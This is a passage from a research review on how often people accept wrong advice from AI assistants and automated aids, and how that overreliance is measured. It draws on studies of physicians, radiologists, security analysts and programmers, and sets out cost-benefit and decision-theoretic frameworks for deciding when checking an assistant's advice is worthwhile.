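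This experiment is a good reason to test both kinds of failure and measure the two kinds of error separately. Half of the participants had experienced silent faults during training, and the other half had only been warned that the aid could fail. The first group looked at more readings while everything seemed normal (19 clicks a minute compared with 14), and fewer of them missed the first silent fault. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and they accepted a later false one about as often as the others did. An operator can watch for faults that an assistant misses and still accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

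It also shows how quickly seeded errors (wrong or missing outputs put in on purpose) become less useful for measuring overreliance. In the group that had only received the warning, 80 per cent missed the first silent fault and 22 per cent missed the second. The groups had only about ten people each, but the drop is what one would expect if people watched more closely after the first failure. Researchers who seed many errors and average the results are therefore partly measuring how people behave after they learn that the assistant can't be trusted.

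### Time until somebody notices

Commission and omission rates don't distinguish an operator who notices the assistant's error after thirty seconds from one who notices after ten minutes, a difference that matters when a plant keeps heating up. Researchers can measure the time from when evidence against the assistant is available to when the operator first acts on it, for example by rejecting the diagnosis or phoning the technician about the pump.

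The average time operators take to notice a false diagnosis is misleading when some never notice it. Suppose all ten operators using one display notice, after four minutes on average. With another display, four of ten notice, after two minutes on average, and six never do. If researchers average only the times of those who noticed, the second display looks twice as fast. They should instead report the share of operators who had noticed after two minutes, after four, and so on until the end of the run. The share for the second display would be higher at first but would never rise above 40 per cent.

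Researchers also have to judge which action should stop the clock. An operator may feel that something is odd well before she does anything. She might open the cooling-water page because she doubts the assistant, or because she checks that page every ten minutes anyway. Rejecting the diagnosis is a less ambiguous sign of doubt, but it comes later, so the measured time includes the time she spent deciding what to do.

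### What operators open before they accept

Counting errors can't reveal complacency while the assistant is right, so Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured participants' checking directly. In an experiment with 24 participants and the same kind of spacecraft simulation, they compared the information each participant looked at with the information needed to fully verify the aid's diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues explain the scoring in their companion experiment. The simulator hid tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings until the participant clicked on them, and it hid them again after ten seconds. The log therefore showed what she had asked to see. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings that a person would need in order to confirm it or rule it out. They then looked at the period between her acknowledging the alarm and ordering a repair, and calculated

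verification score = necessary readings opened / necessary readings.

A score of 0 means the operator accepted the diagnosis without checking it, and a score of 1 means she opened everything she needed. The average was about 0.6.

The score seems to predict who will accept a false diagnosis. Participants who later rejected the false diagnosis had averaged 0.89 over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, while those who accepted it had averaged 0.49. Researchers could therefore have identified many of the people at risk before the aid made its first mistake. However, only about six people rejected the false diagnosis, and people who check thoroughly may also understand the system better, so the comparison doesn't prove that more checking alone would have led the others to reject it.

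At the reactor, verifying "deposits" might require the water temperature on each side of the exchanger, the flow through it and the pressure in the shared pipe. An operator who opens the first three readings scores 0.75 but misses the failing pump, while one who opens only the pressure scores 0.25 and finds it. Researchers should therefore also report whether each operator opened the reading that could have contradicted the assistant. How much checking is enough is a separate question, because operators may not have time for a full check.

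Operators may also know a reading without opening it after the alarm. An operator who looked at the pressure a minute before the message appeared would not have that check counted. In a real control room, many values are permanently on display, and a log of clicks doesn't record a glance. The simulator avoided this by hiding the readings, but each check then required a click, which may have discouraged some checks that people would make at an ordinary control desk. An eye-tracker can record some of what the click log misses.

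With a chat assistant, the researchers should also limit the list to sources that don't depend on the assistant's data. Typing "are you sure about the pressure?" shouldn't count as a check, because the assistant will answer from the same week-old reading.

### Looking without taking it in

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, measured how often a complete check fails. They had 88 engineering students use a later version of the simulation, in which the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the program stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the participant had opened and how the critical ones related to one another. These questions work much like a freeze probe but come straight after the decision.

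Eleven people accepted the false diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had perfect verification scores for that fault, but four of them seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. At most one person, then, understood the contradiction and sided with the aid anyway. Eleven errors are too few to say how common each cause is, but anyone looking only at the log would have thought all five people with perfect scores had checked carefully.

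The distinction affects what a plant should do next. An operator who never opened the pressure page might need the reading shown closer to the message. One who opened the page but didn't register the number might need a display that marks it as abnormal. One who saw and understood the number but still deferred to the assistant may believe that the assistant has information she lacks.

The experiment also compared two measures, the share of readings opened and the time from the alarm to the decision. Participants who had seen the aid give a false diagnosis early on opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92 per cent for those who had not. The two groups' decision times did not differ significantly. Time is easier to record, but an operator may take longer because she is checking, reading the message slowly or busy with something else.

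### Why trust ratings and good intentions are not enough

Researchers also often use questionnaires, which are easier to collect than logs. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, five used a standard questionnaire on trust in automation and four asked about perceived trust in some other way. They conclude that these ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI system appropriately. For example, people may report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them.

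Reichenbach and colleagues measured trust and checking in the same people. After an early false diagnosis, participants' trust ratings dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as the aid got one fault after another right. The share of readings they opened did not change significantly over the same period. Someone with only the ratings would have concluded that they were gradually becoming less careful. They were opening nearly all the readings, so checking could hardly have increased, but it could have fallen substantially as trust recovered.

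Operators can also have good reason to trust an assistant highly, as in the example of 200 decisions, where it is right more often than they are. They would rate it just as highly if they had kept all 30 of their right answers instead of 12, so a single overall rating can't show whether they recognise the particular occasions when the assistant is wrong.

Stated willingness, which Figliè and colleagues recorded, is also a poor substitute for measuring what operators do. An operator may sincerely write on a form after her shift that she would never accept a diagnosis without checking the water pressure, even though the log records that she accepted four that night without opening the pressure page.

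## How often do operators follow wrong advice, and under what conditions?

In nearly every experiment on the question, some people follow wrong advice, but the rate ranges from about a quarter of cases to nine in ten. Much of this spread comes from differences in the tasks, the assistants' errors and what the researchers counted. Most of the evidence concerns doctors judging finished cases. Few researchers have given wrong AI advice to people running a system that changed while they worked.

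### Twenty drone alerts, six wrong verdicts

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people check 20 alerts from a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. The program's verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six, and the researchers chose the alerts so that its stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Participants judged each alert before and after using one of three interfaces. The first showed only the verdict. The second added a dashboard of explanations, such as which features of the data had most influenced the verdict. The third gave the same kinds of explanation through a chat assistant built on a language model.

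| Average per person | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the program's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Corrected own errors when the program was right (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept own right answers when the program was wrong (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

When the program's verdict was wrong, participants with the chat assistant abandoned 89 per cent of their correct answers. They were still more accurate than the verdict-only group, because the program was right much more often than it was wrong. Copying every verdict would have scored 70 per cent, and participants with the chat assistant did barely better.

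In all three groups, RAIR and RSR add up to less than 1 (0.92, 0.79 and 0.59), so on average participants were more likely to switch to the program's verdict when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers picked the alerts by hand and included some on which the program was confidently wrong, so the wrong verdicts may have been unusually persuasive.

The paper concludes that the chat assistant carries a higher risk of overreliance than the dashboard, but the evidence is weak. The 18-point difference in RSR is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which I calculated from the spread of individual scores. The 46-point difference between the chat assistant and the verdict alone is much more convincing, at 3.7 times its standard error. The published test statistic for RSR is 38, but averages and spreads like these would normally give about 10 with 57 people, so perhaps the analysis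 treated several decisions by one person as if they came from different people. Each participant saw only six wrong verdicts, so each person's RSR depends on few decisions.

Participants needed experience with AI or machine learning, but not with drones or security. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 people who work in security operations centres, identifies overreliance on language models as a central concern among them, but it did not test how often they follow wrong recommendations.

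### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. On the questions that three physicians rated, the model was wrong about one time in eight.

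When the physicians were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 per cent). When they were wrong and the model was right, they took its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64 per cent). They changed their answers more often when the model was right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning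 and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

That average includes the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some who could have been misled probably never read the advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

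A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists with little experience classified 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. This experiment also had no unaided baseline.

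*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in an experiment with 223 health professionals, wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without help, while right advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only from 10 per cent or less.

The most useful comparison comes from *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background, hidden from the physician. The researchers could therefore count how often physicians made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

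When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) with the display and in 19 of 47 (40 per cent) without it. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −3 to 37). The 57 per cent figure alone would overstate the assistant's effect, because physicians made many of the same errors without the display.

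When the assistant was right, physicians matched it in 82 per cent of consultations with the display and 64 per cent without it. The display thus moved physicians towards the assistant's answer by about the same amount whether it was right (18 points) or wrong (17 points). They benefited overall because it was right in most consultations. (One of the affiliations listed in the paper is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

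| Study | People | Assistant wrong | Without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 57 with AI experience | 6 of 20 alerts | Not reported | Corrected 35–50% of own errors | Gave up 43–89% of own right answers |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | About 1 in 8 questions | 71% right | Corrected 64% of own errors | Gave up 35% of own right answers |
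| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms | Not reported | 80–82% right | 20–46% right |
| Trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases in one group | No such group | Score of 85% with no errors planted | Score of 73% with errors in half the cases |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family physicians | 51 of 140 consultations | 64% matched it when right, 40% when wrong | 82% matched it | 57% matched it |

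### Single judgements and changing systems

Each drone alert, dermatology question, mammogram and written case required a single judgement. Participants had all the evidence from the start, and nothing got worse while they thought. The simulated consultations, which lasted about six minutes, were less static because physicians had to ask for each piece of information. But the patient's illness did not progress in that time, and the physician's decisions did not affect it.

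The best evidence on a running process still comes from the older spacecraft simulations, which used no language model. Most students accepted the false diagnosis in one of those experiments, but only about one in eight did in a later one. Results this different from similar simulations don't support a general rate for process operators.

It is also unclear whether a changing system would raise or lower the rates. The reactor operator, unlike a radiologist, can see that the temperature keeps rising after she opens the valve, which gives her a second chance to doubt the diagnosis. But she also has a deadline and another reactor to watch, which could make her more likely to follow wrong advice.

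### When the assistant is taken away

Researchers can also test dependence by removing an assistant that has always been right, as Salamon and colleagues did with their sonar overlay. On the harder trials, where the submarine's heading didn't line up with the plot, people with the overlay pointed to the other vessel 20° more accurately than people without it. After the researchers removed the overlay, the same people were 14° less accurate than those who had never had it.

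The half of the overlay group that looked least at the original plot did more than one standard deviation worse than both the other half and the unaided group.

The 14° figure may be too high because the researchers analyzed only people who had performed better than chance during training, which left 38 of 41 in the overlay group but only 27 of 40 in the unaided group. This removed the weakest third of the unaided group, while the overlay had probably helped some equally weak people pass. Spatial ability also explains part of the difference within the overlay group. After the researchers accounted for scores on a mental rotation test, looking at the plot no longer significantly predicted accuracy on the harder trials (p = 0.06), though it still did on the easier ones.

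Because the overlay was never wrong, the experiment shows the harm from losing an aid but not how often people accept its errors.

### Workload and time pressure

These trials provide almost no direct evidence on whether time pressure makes people follow wrong advice more often, because none of those in the table randomly gave some people less time. Cusacovich and colleagues examined recent workload, measured as the number of consultations a physician had completed in the previous two hours. The assistant seemed to help less when workload was higher (odds ratio 0.46 for each standard deviation), but the confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.10. The analysis also concerned overall diagnostic accuracy, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown that busy physicians follow more wrong advice.

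A programming experiment provides indirect evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on these tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer times may reflect more thorough checking, but they also include the time spent fixing the defect, and participants chose their own pace. The agent also edited the file itself instead of only giving advice.

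People interviewed before that experiment said they checked less when rushing. This is plausible and fits the account that attributes complacency to competing tasks. A proper test would give two groups the same wrong advice with different deadlines.

### Expertise

Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, accuracy was lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones by 60 percentage points among the least experienced radiologists, 57 among the moderately experienced and 37 among the most experienced. The most experienced radiologists still classified only 46 per cent of mammograms correctly with wrong suggestions, compared with 82 per cent with right ones.

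In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. These percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with fixing more defects. This suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than familiarity with the tool, although a study of 36 people could have missed a moderate effect of experience with agents. The physicians in Pakistan were misled even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

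Less expert people also gain the most from good advice. In the simulated consultations, the display raised accuracy by 35 points among the physicians who did worst without it. For the best quarter of physicians, the estimated change was −3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Similarly, accuracy rose by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 points on the easiest quarter.

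Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. The researchers used the unaided results to decide who was weak and which cases were hard. A physician who was unlucky in the unaided consultations would count as weak and then appear to improve with the assistant, even if the assistant had no effect. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses. The loss on easy cases still deserves a follow-up, because physicians usually get those cases right unaided and a wrong suggestion can lead them into error.

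### Past reliability and recent failures

The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build credibility. Those suggestions may have made the later errors more convincing, but every radiologist saw all ten, so the size of their effect is unknown.

Seeing a failure can make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. In the programming experiment, two of the six tasks had a defect that made the checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one of these tasks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty. But the 11 cases came from six people, and across the whole experiment participants fixed about the same share of hidden defects before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after one (40 per cent).

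Participants also saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. They fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They may have improved because they learned that they had missed something and became more careful, or because they had more practice.

Researchers seldom study what people do after an AI makes an error. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky decisions. Only one deliberately introduced AI errors, and its participants' reliance fell less than their trust. An operator who says she trusts the assistant less after a mistake may therefore keep following its advice much as before.

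### How visible the error is

Participants in the programming experiment missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail, but they couldn't move on to the next task until the checks passed, so the comparison with hidden defects is not quite fair.

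Even within the hidden group, some defects were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. The choice of planted error can therefore affect an experiment's result more than most of the conditions in this section, and one study's errors may be much harder to catch than another's even if both have the same error rate.

The wrong diagnosis at the reactor is like a hidden defect, whereas a reported temperature of 840 °C would have been a visible one.

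### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help people catch an error by exposing bad reasoning, or it could make the error more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's advice on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and images. One group worked alone. The others saw a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

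| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis wrong | Gain in accuracy over no help | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 cases | 5 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| List of five | 7 of 20 cases | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 cases | 12 points | 30% |

The list of diagnoses did worst, although it is meant to keep radiologists thinking about alternatives. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down. Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain in accuracy, but radiologists followed its errors about as often as they followed a wrong single diagnosis given with little or no explanation. These figures give little evidence that the reasoning helped them catch mistakes.

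GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format, so its errors also differed between formats. The four errors in the step-by-step format may have been easier to spot than the seven in the list. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Much of its benefit may have come from GPT-4 making better diagnoses, though this analysis also left out the cases where the format was most likely to matter.

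In the dermatology study, physicians relied on the model much more when they thought its sources supported its answer. When the model was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. They also accepted correct advice more often when they thought a source supported it, in 77 per cent of cases compared with 34 per cent when they did not.

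This doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The researchers told the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. To establish the cause, researchers would have to randomly attach supportive or unsupportive sources to the same wrong answer.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Across this experiment and the drone experiment, several kinds of explanation failed to protect people from wrong advice, and at least one probably made them follow it more.

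### Warnings and first judgements

Warning about the particular case seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases. ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

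The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Such models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they may share the errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. The physician would then see a green light next to a wrong answer. The group also received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

There is less evidence on whether it matters if operators see the advice before or after making their own judgement. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. This supports using either order to improve average performance, but it provides little evidence about how physicians respond to wrong advice.

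Asking operators for their own answer first doesn't prevent overreliance. Everyone in the drone and dermatology experiments gave an answer before using the interface or seeing the advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. They might have abandoned more if the advice had come first, but neither experiment tested this. Nguyen and colleagues recommend going further by requiring operators to check the program's claim against the data before they can confirm it, but they have not yet tested this requirement.

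### Good advice that people didn't use

Underreliance appears in the same experiments. The people checking drone alerts kept at least half of the errors that the program could have corrected. Physicians in the dermatology study rejected right advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they needed it, and they gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 17 other cases. When an assistant is usually right, missed corrections can outnumber the cases in which it misleads someone.

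Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, there were 50 participants, and those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent while those without it scored 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 therefore missed most of the available benefit, though they had to write their own questions and may have received worse answers than the researchers did.

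Two trials found very little sign of overreliance. In a crossover trial of an AI system for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports only 12 observations (0.2 per cent) in which a pathologist did harm by adopting a wrong AI answer. This suggests little total harm, but the percentage is of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often pathologists followed the AI when it was wrong. If the AI had been wrong in 2 per cent of observations, for example, those 12 cases would be about a tenth of its errors.

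*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some physicians could see a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these physicians' notes from those of the other physicians, and it did little better than guessing. They conclude that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. The result is good evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about rare errors, because a physician who accepted one wrong assessment in fifty would hardly change the overall pattern.

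### Did people who followed wrong advice know less?

None of the trials with wrong AI advice described above reports separate situation awareness scores for people who followed the advice and people who didn't. The drone experiment came close by asking participants about their understanding of the detection program. Average understanding was slightly higher with the chat assistant (3.78) than with the dashboard (3.68), while chat assistant users kept fewer of their right answers. However, the questions were about the program rather than the attack, and the results compare the two groups rather than individuals within them.

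In the programming experiment, eye movements didn't reliably distinguish people who fixed a hidden defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it made fewer fixations per minute overall, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who had fixed one defect and missed another. Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading the code, while those who missed it spent 43 per cent.

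The most direct evidence is still the spacecraft experiment in which researchers questioned students immediately after they accepted or rejected a false diagnosis. Nearly all of the eleven students who accepted it did so without knowing what the instruments showed.

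## How much reliance on an assistant is justified?

Whether the students who accepted the false diagnosis in the spacecraft simulation relied too much depends on how much time a proper check would have taken and what it could have prevented. An operator who fully verified every message would have no time left to run the plant, so it must sometimes be reasonable to accept advice unchecked.

### What the operator could have known

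An operator who follows advice that turns out to be wrong hasn't necessarily overrelied. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications. The AI system recommends approving both, and the bank follows its advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by results, the bank was right to rely on the AI for the first loan but not the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

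Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. RAIR and RSR also use it to classify decisions. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent, a person who is unsure should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

That expectation can draw on different information. An operator who knows only the assistant's record does best by always following whichever of the two is usually right. She can do better by also considering the case in front of her, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The recommendation itself can help too. If the assistant almost never reports a pump failure falsely but often misses one, she can accept "the pump is failing" immediately and scrutinize only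 "the pump is fine".

This standard compares the assistant's answer with the operator's own, but leaves out her option to check before choosing. If the assistant is right 98 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent, she should prefer its diagnosis to her guess. It could still be careless to open the valve without first checking the water pressure.

### When a check is worth its cost

Four quantities decide whether a check pays. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss that the operator avoids by finding it, and c the cost of checking. A check prevents a loss only if the advice is wrong and she finds the error, so its expected gain is p × d × L. She should check when

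p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check finds four errors in five (d = 0.8) and takes €5 of the operator's time, and an undetected wrong diagnosis spoils a batch worth €500. If 2 per cent of messages are wrong, a check saves an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × €500 = €8, which is more than it costs. If 1 per cent are wrong, it saves an expected €4, which is less than it costs.

The break-even point is p = c/(d × L), or 1.25 per cent. An operator who accepts the message without checking has therefore overrelied at 2 per cent but not at 1 per cent, even if she acts the same way and the diagnosis is wrong both times.

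The relevant p is the chance that this particular message is wrong, given what the operator can see. Suppose that 1 per cent of messages are wrong overall, but she reads in the shift log that technicians have just replaced a gauge. If such an entry is ten times as likely to accompany a wrong message as a right one, the chance of an error rises to about 9 per cent. The expected gain from checking is then about €37, so it is no longer reasonable to accept the message unchecked.

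L also depends on when she discovers the failing pump, because finding the error saves little if it is too late to start the standby. Checks can also mislead her into rejecting good advice. If that happens with 5 per cent of correct messages and costs €100 each time, the expected gain at p = 0.02 falls by €4.90, and the check no longer pays.

Designers can change how much reliance is justified if they make the assistant's answers easier to check. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI outperform either one alone only if they let the person verify the AI's answer. In their example, finding a route through a maze takes a long search, but anyone can quickly check a route that the AI has drawn. They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people with AI did better than either alone. People with AI also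 did better than either alone in three of the other 24, but in those three they did equally well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes that verification is necessary. An explanation can be useful if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong, even though it proves nothing about the particular case. In the checking rule, such an explanation changes the operator's estimate of p, while a route drawn through a maze lowers c. Both can improve her decision about whether to accept the advice.

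### What the rule leaves out

Operators rarely know the assistant's error rate, p. A run of 240 correct diagnoses is only just enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below the break-even point of 1.25 per cent. Somebody must also have confirmed each diagnosis, so an operator who never checks can't find out whether her reliance was justified. The error rate can also change when the supplier updates the software or a technician replaces a gauge. It therefore makes sense to verify some messages at random, even when checking isn't worthwhile under the rule, because the results also improve later decisions.

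Rare catastrophes also make L hard to estimate. Suppose 99 wrong diagnoses in 100 cost €500 each, but the hundredth leads to a reactor rupture that costs €1 million. The average loss is then about €10,500, and at p = 0.01 a check has an expected gain of about €84. Someone who estimated L from the plant's ordinary mishaps would calculate a gain of €4 and stop checking. Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a plant could not survive, so for some actions managers may reasonably require a check whatever the calculation shows.

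The rule also ignores what an operator learns from a check even when the advice was right. If she opens the cooling-water page, she learns the pressure, which she may need ten minutes later for a different decision. If V is the value of what she learns for later decisions, she should check when p × d × L + V > c. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a V of just over €1 makes the check worthwhile. V is hard to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that situation awareness is useful only for catching the assistant's mistakes.

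### Following too often or following in the wrong cases

The rule applies to one message at a time, but *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates many decisions together. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Its "reliance level" is the switch fraction, calculated as a share of initial disagreements.

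In the earlier example of 200 decisions about the cooling-water pump, the operators and the assistant disagreed in 80 cases. Suppose that in 55 of these, the assistant had used a recent pressure reading and was right 45 times. In the other 25, it had used an old reading and was right only 5 times. The operators could see how old each reading was.

An ideal decision-maker would follow the assistant when the reading was recent and the operator's first answer when the reading was old. That gives a reliance level of 55/80, or 69 per cent. The operators followed the assistant in 58 of the 80 cases, or 73 per cent, so they relied on it slightly too much.

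| Quantity | What it represents | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline, R₀ | Always following the assistant, the better of the two | 160 |
| Actual performance, B | What the operators achieved | 162 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ | Following the assistant 58 times, but in the best cases | 173.2 |
| Rational benchmark, R | Using the information perfectly | 175 |

Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall into two parts:

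reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the assistant too often or too rarely. Here it is 1.8/15, or 12 per cent of the possible improvement over the baseline. Discrimination loss comes from following the assistant in the wrong cases, and is 11.2/15, or 75 per cent. The operators achieved the remaining 13 per cent.

A manager who noticed only that the operators followed the assistant too often might warn them to trust it less. If they then followed it three fewer times, but chose those three cases no better than before, they would lose about two right answers and avoid about one wrong one, because 40 of their 58 switches were correct. Their score would fall to about 161. They need help recognising when the assistant has used old data, which a time stamp beside the pressure could provide. Information about the assistant's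 overall accuracy is more useful to people who misjudge how often it is right.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. The reliance loss was very small and the discrimination loss was large, although participants followed the AI too often and the original researchers had suspected that overreliance was why explanations brought no benefit. In a second experiment, on the risk that defendants would be re-arrested, people who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore bring people closer to the right rate of reliance without helping them spot the AI's errors.

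The ideal decision-maker is difficult to estimate from real data. If every case is unique, a calculation can match each one to its known result and treat the right answer as predictable, which makes people's discrimination look worse than it was. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, and report that their conclusions held. The method allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit an operator who sets a valve somewhere between the two.

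It also defines overreliance differently from this report. An operator can follow the assistant exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would and still accept some messages she had good reason to check.

### How reliance limits the quality of decisions

Guo and colleagues need a first answer from the operator. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out what can be concluded without one when a decision has two options. They start from adherence, another name for the agreement fraction.

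If an assistant is right 90 times in 100 and an operator overrides it 21 times, at most ten of those overrides can be correct, because the assistant made only ten errors. At least 11 must replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the operator will do worse than the assistant. People can't beat an assistant with accuracy Acc if their adherence, the share of its answers they accept, is below 2 × Acc − 100 per cent. For an assistant that is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit is 98 per cent. The limit applies to overrides, not checks, so an operator can check every message and still stay above it.

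Above the limit, the result depends on which recommendations people follow. If an assistant is right 70 per cent of the time and people follow 70 per cent of its recommendations, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. If they can't tell right advice from wrong, the expected figure is

A × Acc + (1 − A) × (1 − Acc),

where A is adherence. This gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent.

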